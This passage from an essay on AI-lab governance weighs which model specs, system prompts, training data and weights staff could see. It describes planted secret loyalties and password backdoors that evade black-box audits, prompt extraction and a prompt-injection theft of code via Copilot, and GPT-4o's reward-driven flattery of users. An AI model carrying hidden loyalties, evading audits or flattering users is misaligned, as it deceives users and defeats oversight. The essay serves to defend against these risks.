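# Which information about model behavior AI labs could show to all staff: specifications, system prompts, customer instructions, training data and weights

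## What shapes a model's behavior, and why staff might need to see it

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and then write answers, computer code and commands for other software. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, known as AI labs, train the most capable ones. Several kinds of information shape a model's behavior: a document about how it should behave, the examples it learns from, the trained model itself, and text that the lab or its customers place before each conversation. Labs publish some of this information and keep the rest inside the company, often within the teams that work on it.

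How much of this material to show all employees is a question of internal governance for a lab. Employees who can see what goes into a model might notice if someone, such as an executive, makes it serve private ends. But each additional person with access could also leak the material or have it stolen. The right balance may differ between a page of instructions and the trained model, so it helps to know first what each kind of material is.

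### One answer, traced back

Suppose a bank runs a chatbot on a lab's model, and a customer asks whether to move some savings into the bank's new fund. The chatbot describes the fund, mentions the fees and suggests talking to an adviser.

The bank's customer wrote the user message and could have reworded it in seconds. The bank's own text came before that message, where the customer couldn't see it. This text is an example of customer instructions, the standing instructions that a lab's business customer writes for whatever it builds on the lab's model. They might tell the model to use a certain name, discuss only the business's products, or pass complaints to a person. The bank's developers can rewrite theirs in minutes. Anthropic calls such businesses operators, and in presenting the rules for its model Claude, it names three parties whose wishes the model has to weigh: Anthropic, the operators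 and the end users.

If the customer had asked the same thing in ChatGPT, which OpenAI runs itself, OpenAI would have supplied the text before the message. This text, the lab's system prompt, sets the model's role and rules for that product. Lab employees with the right permission can change it as quickly as the bank can change its own prompt.

A model's behavior also depends on its weights, the learned numbers it uses to compute the next word from the words so far. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the lab. Weights are set by training rather than written by hand, and they stay fixed while a customer chats with the model. A lab can swap one finished set for another in about a day, but making a new set takes weeks or months.

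A first, very large training run on general text gives the weights their broad knowledge. Fine-tuning data then shape how the model uses that knowledge, and the advice to see an adviser probably comes from there. The lab's research and product teams choose these data, which include example answers, comparisons between answers, grading rules and practice tasks. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), trainers first show the model ideal responses written by people or older models. The model then writes its own responses, "reward signals" score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The signals cover such things as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and how much each one counts affects the model's behavior.

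The influence furthest back is the model specification, or spec, a document stating how the model should behave. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which it last revised in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation": it describes the behavior OpenAI wants but not how to produce it. Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the spec or propose changes, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final version. Someone could edit the text in an afternoon, but the model doesn't change until it is trained further. OpenAI tries to keep the document no more than about three months ahead of its models.

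These layers can conflict, so labs rank them. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes OpenAI's arrangement: the company writes the spec, sets boundaries and trains models to follow them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. The bank may restrict the chatbot to discussing the bank's own products, and the customer may ask for blunter answers, but if the training has worked, neither can get bomb-making instructions from it.

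In April 2025, OpenAI had to change both the system prompt and the model itself to correct a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them toward impulsive actions. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday staff could see that the behavior was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt. On Monday they began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Retraining is much slower, and OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in roughly a year.

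Working out which layer was at fault took longer. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, first said that the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The blogger Simon Willison (2025) then compared the old and new prompts, which a hacker had extracted from the model, and found that the old one told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. But OpenAI's fuller account a few days later attributed the problem mostly to training. A new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, had combined with other changes to weaken the signal that had been limiting flattery. The spec forbade flattery the whole time, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025).

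Nobody seems to have intended any of this, so it isn't a case of misuse, but it does suggest the limits of partial access. An employee who could read only the spec would have found nothing wrong with it, while one who could read only the prompt would have found a suspicious line and might well have stopped looking.

### Reading, changing and asking

"Access" to any of these layers can mean three things. Read access lets a person see an item, write access lets them change it, and query access lets them ask the model questions and see its answers. Every ChatGPT user has query access. An engineer might have read access to the system prompt but need a colleague's approval to change it.

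People who can only query a model can sometimes get it to reveal the texts that shape its behavior. Late in 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its core values. As Willison (2026) recounts, the document was not in the system prompt. Claude had learned it in training, which Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed, and in January 2026 Anthropic published the full constitution. It runs to more than 35,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), over ten times the length of the system prompt that Anthropic had published for the same model. The hacker who extracted ChatGPT's prompts also had only query access. For some texts, then, a lab that lets people talk to the model has already given up part of the secrecy it might want to protect.

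In information security, confidentiality concerns who can see something, and integrity concerns whether anyone has altered it without authority or in secret. For AI systems, *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) defines confidentiality as keeping weights, training data and users' conversations private, and integrity as nobody having tampered with the weights, the data or the systems that train and run the model. A thief who copies the weights breaches confidentiality but not integrity, while an executive who secretly adds a line to the system prompt breaches integrity but not confidentiality. Banerjee and Aarne think that companies and governments both give integrity too little attention.

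A lab that gives staff read access gives up some confidentiality, but it does not let them change anything. It does this to protect integrity, in the hope that employees who can see more will catch tampering.

People can check whether a model's weights have been altered without seeing the weights. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper by the research group Forethought on how a small group could use AI to seize power, proposes that the lab compute a short digital fingerprint of the weights right after training and store copies of it in several safe places. If a later fingerprint differs, someone has altered the weights. The check can't detect anything that went wrong before the lab took the first fingerprint, so someone also has to look at what went into the model.

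### The argument for letting employees look

Put as a chain of steps, the argument goes like this:

1. A lab's leader could direct a model to private ends.
2. Doing so leaves traces in at least one of the layers.
3. Employees who see the traces can object, refuse to continue, or report what they saw.
4. So a lab that hides the layers from its employees removes a check on its leaders.

The threat in the opening step can be open or hidden. In the open form, the spec tells the model to put one person's wishes first. In the hidden form, the model has a secret loyalty. The paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The actor might be a foreign state or an executive at the lab. The paper also notes a milder case from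 a deployed product. Grok 4, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, regularly consulted Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called the behavior unintended.

In April 2025 Forethought thought it would be very difficult for a leader to plant a loyalty in a model secretly, because the work took a lot of skilled labor and somebody would notice. It expected that obstacle to shrink. Once AI systems do the research and engineering, an executive with exclusive access to them could have them plant the loyalty, and then have each generation of models pass it on to the next. The shift in labor is well under way. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the creator of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that AI wrote all of their own code contributions in December 2025. Many employees now see parts of a model in the course of their work. As AI takes over that work,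 fewer of them will, and a lab that wants staff to be able to notice a planted loyalty will have to give them read access deliberately.

The step about traces is the weakest, and how weak it is depends on the layer. Anyone who reads English can spot a self-serving line in a system prompt, and outsiders spotted such lines in Grok's in 2025. Weights are numbers that mean nothing to a human reader. Training data fall in between, because people can read any single example but not all of them. Banerjee and Aarne warn that planted examples can bias a model without leaving an obvious mark on the finished system.

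Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained openly available models to favor one politician in a narrow set of circumstances and behave normally otherwise, then tried to detect the favoritism only by questioning the models. When the questioner did not know which politician a model favored, direct questioning and related techniques found nothing, even if the questioner knew the circumstances that triggered the behavior. Knowing the politician helped only a little. Checking the training data worked much better. A second AI model read samples of the data and flagged planted examples, though with more false alarms as the planted share shrank. Lamerton and Roger caution that an attacker could write subtler data that would pass such a check.

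These were fairly small models with an artificial loyalty, so the exact rates may not carry over to a lab's best systems. But the tampering was nearly invisible to people who could only query the models, while a tool with access to the training data could detect it. This is decent evidence for giving staff read access to the data rather than only letting them chat with the model. It also suggests that employees will mostly read the data by running a tool over it and looking at what the tool finds.

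A spec is easy to read but reveals only part of what shapes a model's behavior. Anthropic describes Claude's constitution as the final authority on what it wants the model to be, and aims to keep all its other guidance and training consistent with it. The text is public, but how it shapes the finished model mostly is not. Claude uses the constitution to help produce training data, so in practice a phrase like "be ethical" means roughly what Claude takes it to mean when producing that data. Other processes also contribute to the data, and Anthropic keeps some of its training techniques private for commercial reasons. The constitution also may not cover every model the company runs internally.

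Suppose someone senior had trained the model to drop all its rules for anyone who typed a certain password. The constitution would not have to change. Even a person who read the entire pipeline might miss the password, and ruling it out would take fairly thorough monitoring of the whole company. A secret loyalty can also have no password or other trigger to find. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* separately discusses a model that pursues its hidden goal all the time and uses its own judgment about how.

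Models also depart from their specs without anyone intending it, which makes the reader's job harder. OpenAI says this happens with its own models because training lags behind the text, sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, never covers every situation, and can produce good answers for reasons that fail in new settings. When an employee catches a model breaking the spec, the cause is usually a bug.

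*AIs with Secret Loyalties* concludes that governance and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open loyalties, such as a directive in a spec, but that secret loyalties need technical defenses because they are built to evade scrutiny. This is partly right, since a careful wrongdoer would leave no evidence in the layers that everyone can read. Forethought says auditors need much more than the spec to find a secret loyalty: the model's internals, the training data, ideally the training code, the code that generated the data, the history of changes to that code, and other logs. These are also among the things a lab would least want leaked.

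Yet showing all staff the spec and the system prompts is useful even if it never exposes a careful plot. A leader who wants favors from the model then has to go through training, which is slower and, for now, involves more people. Forethought expects that many would-be power-seekers are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance, so closing off these routes could stop a fair number of them.

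The GPT-4o episode suggests that employees who notice a problem may still be unable to stop it. According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers said before the launch that the model's behavior felt slightly off. The company launched anyway because the standard tests looked good and the users who tried the model liked it, a decision it later called wrong. The testers failed to persuade the company even though nobody had a motive to silence them. An employee who suspects the chief executive would be in a much worse position, with their job at risk and probably no evidence as solid as a test score.

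A readable spec helps a little here. OpenAI notes that a public target lets people tell whether a behavior is a bug or a feature, and an employee who finds an odd grading rule has a stronger objection if a document says the model should do the opposite. Employees can also refuse to take part, which matters because leaders have always needed other people to carry out their plans. That dependence is central to Forethought's explanation of why coups are hard. If AI systems do the work, a refusal hinders the leader very little. Reporting remains useful for longer because a board or a regulator can still act on a report, and for that reason Forethought also asks for whistleblower protections, with secure channels and safeguards against retaliation.

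The conclusion that hiding the layers removes a check is only as strong as the earlier steps in the argument. Even if it holds, it doesn't follow that employees are the only possible check, or that each of them has to see everything. Outside auditors could do some of the checking.

### Forethought's recommendations

Forethought wants labs to share five kinds of information: what their AI systems can do, how people use them (who, for what, and with how much computing power), the model specs, the safeguards against misuse of this kind, and the lab's own assessment of the risk. Users should always get the spec of the model they deal with, so that nobody can secretly make it work against them. For high-stakes uses, such as military work or AI research itself, several independent groups should see the full spec and the public should get a redacted version. Labs should also publish how well their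 models follow their specs.

Forethought says that publishing all of this would be ideal if the only goal were to prevent a seizure of power, but accepts that national security, the danger of misuse and trade secrets will sometimes rule that out. In those cases, the information should still go to several trusted groups: "a significant number of employees", officials in the executive branch, members of the legislature from all major parties, and expert bodies such as government AI safety institutes and independent auditors. The auditors need enough access to confirm that the information is accurate and the redactions are fair, so that people without technical training can rely on it.

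The phrase about employees leaves open how many count as significant and who picks them. Who picks them may matter more, because a leader who chooses the readers can choose friends. A rule that admits everyone removes that choice. It also makes it harder to withdraw a document quietly, because the company will have to explain why it is taking the document away from its whole staff. The usual security argument for having fewer readers applies much less to a spec than to the training data and code, and Forethought asks for access to the data and code for auditors, not for employees in general.

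## How to weigh the cost of showing an item against its value for oversight

A lab deciding whether to show an item to more of its staff has to weigh the security cost, which is the expected harm that the extra readers add, against the oversight value, which is the added chance that one of them notices misuse and can act on it. Nobody can measure either precisely, but some features of an item make the cost plainly small or plainly large, and a lab can check those before estimating either one.

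### Six tests of sensitivity

1. Can outsiders already obtain it? Users have extracted ChatGPT's system prompts just by talking to the model, so hiding those prompts from OpenAI's own accountants protects very little. Staff would still gain from an official copy, because a text coaxed out of a model may be incomplete or garbled.
2. What would a thief or rival gain? A rival that got hold of a chatbot's instructions on tone could make its own chatbot sound similar. A rival that had learned how to train models on people's judgments of their answers, before researchers published the method, could have improved every model it made from then on.
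3. Whose secret is it? An airline's instructions to its chatbot might state how large a refund to offer before passing a complaint to a person. The lab stores that text, but the airline would lose money if passengers learned the figure, so the lab can't decide alone to spread it.
4. Is it compact enough to carry away in memory? An engineer could explain a trick for making training more stable over lunch. Nobody can memorize a training system that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code.
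5. Can the risky part be cut out? A grading rule might penalize any answer that helps someone make a nerve agent, and then list the chemicals to watch for. The lab can show the rule and remove the list.
6. Does it stop working once known? If an abuse filter suspends any account that sends 50 suspicious requests in an hour, a spammer who knows the number will send 49. A hidden test for secret loyalties is just as useless once the person planting the loyalty has read it.

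The example about people's judgments comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report by the research organization RAND. Algorithmic insights are techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. The report lists properties that affect how easily an insight leaks, and several match the tests above: the insight's size, how many people need it for their work, where it is stored, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product.

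Small insights are the hardest to protect, and they aren't necessarily the least valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of the attention mechanism, a central part of the design of today's language models, which is simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call. But how easily an item leaks only matters if a thief would gain something from it. A person can also remember the gist of a model spec, for example, but a rival can do little with it.

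If a lab cuts the risky part of an item before showing it to staff, an executive could hide other lines by labeling them dangerous too. So someone the executive doesn't control has to read the full version and confirm that the lab cut only dangerous material, which is one of the jobs Forethought gives to auditors.

Items that stop working once known pose a different problem, because a lab may have to hide them from its most senior people, who usually have the most access. For example, a test meant to catch a chief executive's tampering has to stay hidden from the chief executive, even if a fairly junior auditor can read it.

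The answers to these tests also change over time. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some innovations give their owner an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years. A system prompt that names an unannounced product is sensitive until launch day and probably harmless the day after. A lab that never reviews its labels will end up hiding a lot of old material for no reason.

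### How leaks and detection grow with the number of readers

Suppose each of *n* readers independently has the same chance *p* of leaking an item in a given year. The chance that none of them leaks it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

The same formula gives the chance that at least one reader catches misuse, if *p* is now the chance that a single reader notices it and speaks up. The table uses illustrative numbers, since nobody has measured the real ones. In it, each reader has a 0.05% chance of leaking the item in a year and, if misuse occurs, a 1% chance of noticing it and speaking up. The last row represents the whole staff of a large lab.

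| Readers | Chance of a leak in a year | Chance that someone speaks up about misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1% | 18% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 87% |
| 4,000 | 86% | nearly 100% |

The chance of detection levels off much sooner than the chance of a leak. With about 460 readers, the chance of detection reaches 99%, while the chance of a leak is still only about 21%. On this formula, adding the remaining 3,500 people would barely improve detection but would keep raising the chance of a leak.

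Whether that risk matters depends on how much harm a leak would do. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that someone makes the model serve their private ends, and that catching them would prevent $10 billion of harm. A method that was certain to catch them would then be worth $100 million a year.

A routine system prompt might cost the lab $100,000 in embarrassment if it leaked. With 4,000 readers, the expected cost is about $86,000 a year, far below $100 million, so the lab can show the prompt to everyone without precise estimates.

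If a leak of a valuable training technique would cost $300 million, showing it to 20 readers has an expected leak cost of $3 million and an expected detection benefit of $18 million. With 200 readers, the figures are $29 million and $87 million. With 4,000, they are $259 million and $100 million, so showing it to nobody would be better. The expected cost exceeds the expected benefit past about 800 readers. The best number is about 200, which happens to be the figure in one of Anthropic's rules on access.

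If a leak would cost $1 billion, the best number of readers falls to about 70. If it would cost more than about $2 billion, even the first reader isn't worth adding, because the 1% chance of detection they add is worth $1 million, and the 0.05% chance of a leak costs more than that.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that a reader is 20 times as likely to speak up about misuse as to leak the item. They also assume that misuse would leave a trace in the item, but a loyalty planted through the training data might leave no trace in the spec.

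The chance of a leak also grows with time. If 200 people can read an item for five years, the chance that at least one of them leaks it is about 39%, so a secret that stays useful for years should have fewer readers than the yearly figures suggest. A lab should count only the risk that wider access adds. If 200 engineers already work with a technique, the lab already runs a 9.5% yearly chance of a leak, and opening the technique to all 4,000 staff raises that to 86%.

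### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

Readers influence one another and respond to the same events. A round of layoffs may leave hundreds of people resentful in the same month, and one successful hacking campaign may expose many accounts at once. If leaks cluster in bad years, the chance of at least one leak in a typical year is lower than the formula gives for the same average risk per reader.

Clustering also lowers the chance of detection, which is a more serious problem for the case for openness. Suppose that half the time a company's staff are so afraid of dismissal that nobody speaks up, and that the other half of the time each reader has a 2% chance of doing so. Each reader's average chance is still 1%, but 200 readers now give a 49% chance of detection instead of 87%, and 4,000 readers give 50%. Adding more readers can't raise the chance above 50%, because half the time none of them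 would speak up. At such a company, protecting people who object would do more for oversight than showing staff another document.

Showing an item to more people may also make each of them less likely to act. An employee who sees a strange line in a prompt that 4,000 colleagues can read may reasonably assume that someone has already asked about it. Even when employees do speak up, the company may not act on their concerns. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

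The formula doesn't account for how the readers are chosen. If a leader picks 200 friends, and each has a 0.05% chance of speaking up instead of 1%, the chance of detection falls from 87% to 9.5%. The friends may be no better than anyone else at keeping their laptops secure, so the lab takes on the risk of 200 readers and gets little of the benefit. The possibility of such handpicking is the best reason to show a harmless item to all 4,000 people, even though the chance of detection levels off at a few hundred readers.

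A single average leak rate also hides big differences between leakers. An employee who complains to a journalist about a system prompt does a different kind of harm from an agent who passes a training technique to a hostile government. Some insights are dangerous only if they reach someone with enough computing power, data and skilled engineers to use them, though a thief who lacks these could sell the insights to someone who has them.

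This kind of harm depends on whether any of the readers is an agent. If a state has one agent on a staff of 4,000, showing an item to everyone reaches the agent, while showing it to 200 people chosen at random has a 5% chance of doing so. But an agent will try to join the group that has access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a capable state could train its people to be strong candidates for sensitive jobs before they apply. A small group with a very valuable secret may therefore be more likely to contain an agent than a random group of the same size, so the lab has to rely on vetting and on limiting what each member can see.

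### RAND's account of how insights leak

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published a report extending an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights. They drew on a literature search, interviews and a workshop with 20 experts. They identify 44 attack vectors, or ways of stealing an insight, in nine categories. Of these, 38 come from the report on weights and six are new: watching or listening from outside a building, placing devices inside it, reading over someone's shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation, learning them from former employees, and poisoning a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets.

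Most of the new vectors work because people can state, see or overhear an insight. A thief may be able to steal an idea by photographing a whiteboard, but can't copy a large file of weights that way.

The experts rated how feasible each vector would be for five classes of attacker, and they rated human channels as highly feasible for every class, including amateurs. Using these channels takes little technical skill, because the weakness is on the company's side. Researchers like to discuss their work, and conferences and dinners encourage it. They may not realize which details are secret. People who leave the company take their knowledge with them, perhaps without thinking of it as the company's property.

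This is good evidence that passwords and encryption can't protect an insight on their own, but weaker evidence about how often such leaks happen. The experts judged whether an attack could work, which doesn't give us the yearly leak rate we need for the arithmetic. Most of them also came from security, with only one listed as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety, so the group knew more about stopping theft than about what researchers lose when they can't talk to each other.

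A few months later, a case at OpenAI involved one of the channels on the list. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. On about September 30, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier. On October 9, US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of trying to record conversations in the room, where people often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with government. He had no authority to attend meetings there.

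The engineer pleaded not guilty in November to a single charge of intercepting spoken communications, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report that relays The Wall Street Journal. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that a judge later granted him bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government. So nobody has established who planted the recorder or for whom.

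Someone can plant a recorder in a room and collect secrets without having permission to read any documents, so the number of authorized readers is a poor guide to the risk from recorders. Keeping a secret among a few executives may even make their meeting room a better target. Letting all staff read the model spec would not make a recorder more useful.

### Compartments and the five security levels

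RAND mainly recommends compartmentalization, which means showing each person only the information their work requires, so that a careless or dishonest employee can give away only part of it. A lab could keep a few large files on well-guarded servers, but its insights are spread across code, notes, laptops, chat messages and memories. It therefore tries to reduce the number of places that hold them and the number of people who know all of them.

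How far a lab should go depends on the attacker it wants to stop. The report sets out five levels, and each includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of what the lab adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Basic monitoring, private test copies of models |
| 2 | A capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Informal need-to-know sharing, security training, protection for whistleblowers |
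| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal labels and compartments, a program for detecting insider threats |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and state support | Cryptographic barriers between compartments, two-person access to the most sensitive insights |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years, up to $1 billion and state support | Isolated buildings, no staff shared between the top compartments |

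Level 3 matters most for deciding what employees may read, because at this level security must also guard against employees. At level 2, a team avoids sharing sensitive research with people who don't need it. At level 3, the lab defines its compartments in writing, gives them code names, lists who may have access to each one, and enforces the list in its computer systems. Documents carry sensitivity labels and watermarks. Staff sign a separate confidentiality agreement for each compartment, and the lab monitors information that moves between compartments.

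The lab also starts monitoring its staff more closely, by screening new hires, carrying out spot checks, and using software to look for unusual user behavior. It bans personal devices and removable storage from AI research and restricts copying and screenshots. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the loss of flexibility at this level, but think a company can still meet it within a recognizable corporate structure. Levels 4 and 5 would change how the whole organization works.

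Some of these measures could hinder oversight. An employee who suspects a planted loyalty may open documents outside their usual work, save copies and compare them with a colleague's. Software built to find spies could easily flag this. Dividing the work into compartments would also help an executive who wanted to plant the loyalty, since each engineer would see only one piece and might have no reason to find it odd.

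Other security measures help with both problems. Level 2 includes protected channels for whistleblowers. Level 4 includes mandatory vacations and rotation of duties, because people tend to notice irregularities when they take over someone else's job. Two-person access makes it harder to steal an insight alone, and a similar rule for changes would make it harder to tamper with a model in secret.

The report can't settle how to weigh the risk of showing an item against its value for oversight, because it is about theft and leakage and covers integrity only where it affects confidentiality. A lab that followed it closely could become very good at keeping secrets without getting any better at noticing that its own leader had altered a model.

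RAND also takes "no normative stance" on which insights deserve protection. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues ask only what a lab would probably need to do if it wanted to protect a given insight from a given attacker. Whether an insight deserves protection depends on how dangerous it is, how soon others would discover it anyway, what competitors are doing, and how fast AI ought to advance. People disagree about all of these, and the experts did too. They broadly accepted that strong security works and is expensive, but disagreed about whether it was worth the price in particular companies.

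They don't match protective measures to types of insight either. A training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in its inventor's memory, and each form leaks differently. This is a fair reason to avoid a simple table of rules. But it leaves the most important decision to each lab, and a lab that doesn't want employees to see something can always call it sensitive.

### Rating the harm and limiting the sharing

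Governments and security teams have older methods for labeling information, and two are useful here because they cover different halves of the problem. The first is FIPS 199, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2004 for federal agencies. An agency separately rates the likely harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability (people's ability to reach the information when they need it). The rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if serious, and high if severe or catastrophic.

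Separate ratings for confidentiality and integrity suit AI labs well. A published spec needs no confidentiality rating, since anyone can read it, but it might rate high for integrity, because a secret change could alter how a model treats millions of people. A list of passwords would rate high for both. A lab that simply labeled both items "sensitive" might restrict access to the spec when it needs a reliable record of every edit instead.

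Agencies can lose this distinction at the next step, when they follow a companion standard, FIPS 200, and rate a whole computer system by its highest single mark. That rating makes sense for choosing how strongly to defend the system, but using it to decide who may read what is on the system would be a mistake.

The Traffic Light Protocol deals with sharing instead of harm. Security teams use it when they warn each other about attacks, and FIRST, an international association of such teams, maintains it. The person who supplies the information picks a color:

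- Red: only the individual recipients may have it.
- Amber: recipients may share it within their organization and with its clients, where those people need to know. A stricter version leaves out the clients.
- Green: recipients may share it within their wider community but not publicly.
- Clear: anyone may have it.

The protocol is better than FIPS 199 at handling whose secret something is, because the supplier of the information chooses the label. A bank could mark its chatbot's instructions with the stricter amber label, and the lab would have to ask before sharing them further. But the colors don't measure harm, and a nervous supplier can mark everything red. The protocol also relies on recipients to follow the labels, since a label doesn't stop anyone from forwarding an email.

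Neither FIPS 199 nor the Traffic Light Protocol sets a minimum audience. Under FIPS 199, a federal agency can rate a document as harmless and still show it to nobody, and the protocol's "clear" label permits sharing but doesn't require it. Oversight also requires a list of people who must be able to see an item and whom a leader can't quietly remove. A lab could use FIPS 199 to estimate the harm from disclosure and follow the Traffic Light Protocol in letting suppliers limit sharing, but it would have to write that list itself.

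### When harmless items reveal a secret together

Labels usually apply to one item at a time, which can mislead because items that reveal little separately may reveal more together. Suppose a lab lets all 4,000 of its staff see the categories of practice tasks it uses in training, a calendar of training runs, and a weekly chart of test scores. Someone who lines these up by date may see that mathematics scores jumped just after the lab added a certain category of task. The lab has then shown all its staff which part of its training method works, although nobody decided to share that.

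In 1979, the US government sued a magazine, The Progressive, to stop it from printing an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no access to classified documents and had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. A court blocked the article for months, until similar material appeared elsewhere and the government dropped the case.

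Nobody can check in advance what every combination of items would reveal. Ten items make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, before counting groups of three. The work of finding a revealing combination by hand used to provide some protection. AI systems remove much of that protection, because an employee can ask an assistant to read everything they have permission to open and look for patterns.

An assistant may have wider access than the employee using it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could reveal parts of it to people who lack permission to see them. They cite a 2025 demonstration in which researchers used instructions hidden in text to extract code and passwords from private projects through GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant. A lab that wants to show its staff more should therefore limit the assistant to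 what each employee is permitted to see.

The lab can also rate a new item together with what its readers already have. The National Institute of Standards and Technology recommends something similar in its guide to applying FIPS 199, because information that is harmless alone can be highly sensitive in aggregate. A small change is often enough to keep readers from connecting the items. In the training example, the lab could leave the exact dates off the calendar and publish scores once a quarter. Employees would still see what kinds of tasks shape the model, which is the part most relevant to oversight.

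People looking for tampering need to combine items too. A strange batch of training examples may look like a mistake until someone compares it with the record of who ordered it and the spec it contradicts. If these items together would also reveal valuable techniques, the lab can't show all of them to everyone, so it needs a small group with permission to compare them. At RAND's level 5, where nobody may work in two of the top compartments, the lab would have to make an exception for that group.

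## Model specifications, published and internal

Of the five kinds of information, the model spec is the easiest for an employee to read, and OpenAI and Anthropic have already put theirs online. If each lab had only one such document, there would be little left to decide. But a lab may have four kinds of text that describe how a model should behave:

- the published spec
- supplementary guidelines, which give the model more detailed instructions on particular subjects and which the lab may keep private
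- specs for models that the published one doesn't cover, such as a model that only the lab's researchers use
- grader rules, which tell the people or AI systems that score a model's answers what to reward

An executive who wanted to add a self-serving instruction could hide it much better in an unpublished guideline than in the published spec, where outsiders would soon find it. So employees need to know which other documents exist, as well as what the published one says.

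### What the labs publish

Because OpenAI lets all its staff comment on the Model Spec, employees can object to a passage before the public sees it. But OpenAI says the spec leaves out parts of the training process, some distinctions in internal policy, and details such as the exact recipe for training a particular behavior. OpenAI omits the recipes because they may change while the behavior it wants stays the same. Omitting them also prevents rivals from learning them from the spec.

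The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared AI companies in 2025. Its *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* notes that OpenAI keeps a public history of every version of its spec, and that OpenAI's usage policies override the spec if the two conflict. An employee who checks only the spec could therefore miss a rule that overrides it, though the usage policies are public too.

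On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also dropped most of its rules on style and began calling the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant". OpenAI said its models did not yet fully reflect the new text.

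Five days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found that the company's red-line principles, its highest-level commitments on human safety and rights, had not changed, and that the order in which the model ranks instructions was fundamentally the same. But OpenAI had moved the rule about controlling the side effects of the model's actions from a level that nobody can override to one that a user can. The official changelog listed this change, and it may make little practical difference. Still, one outsider with both versions could find every altered rule in less than a week, which would have been impossible if OpenAI had published only the latest version.

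Claude's constitution, which Anthropic has published, covers fewer models than its name suggests. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, says that the document covers the "mainline, general-access Claude models" and that some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it. Joe Carlsmith (2026), who helped write the constitution, said in a talk at Yale Law School, speaking for himself, that such a document would ideally also cover models that a company uses only internally, research models, and "helpful-only" models, which follow instructions without the usual refusals. Claude's constitution doesn't necessarily cover those.

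Anthropic also gives Claude supplementary guidelines. The announcement lists medical advice, cybersecurity requests, jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to break its rules) and the use of software tools as possible subjects, but it doesn't include the guidelines. Anthropic says that it aims to release further materials and that the guidelines should never conflict with the constitution. Outsiders can't check for conflicts in guidelines they haven't seen, but an employee with access to both texts could do so in an afternoon. This is a good reason to show the guidelines to staff who had no part in writing them.

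Other companies were slower to publish. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no detailed spec from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, or from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Google has since published a report on responsible AI. Szczepanski (2026), in *Gemini*, describes it as an account of the legal and organizational arrangements for governing Google's models. Such a report is more useful for learning who checks Gemini than how Gemini should answer. xAI has published the system prompt of its model Grok, which is a different layer from a spec.

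The 2025 list is probably out of date in places. Microsoft published a rulebook for its AI in September 2026. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers around the world have begun to publish specs.

### Why the whole staff could read a spec

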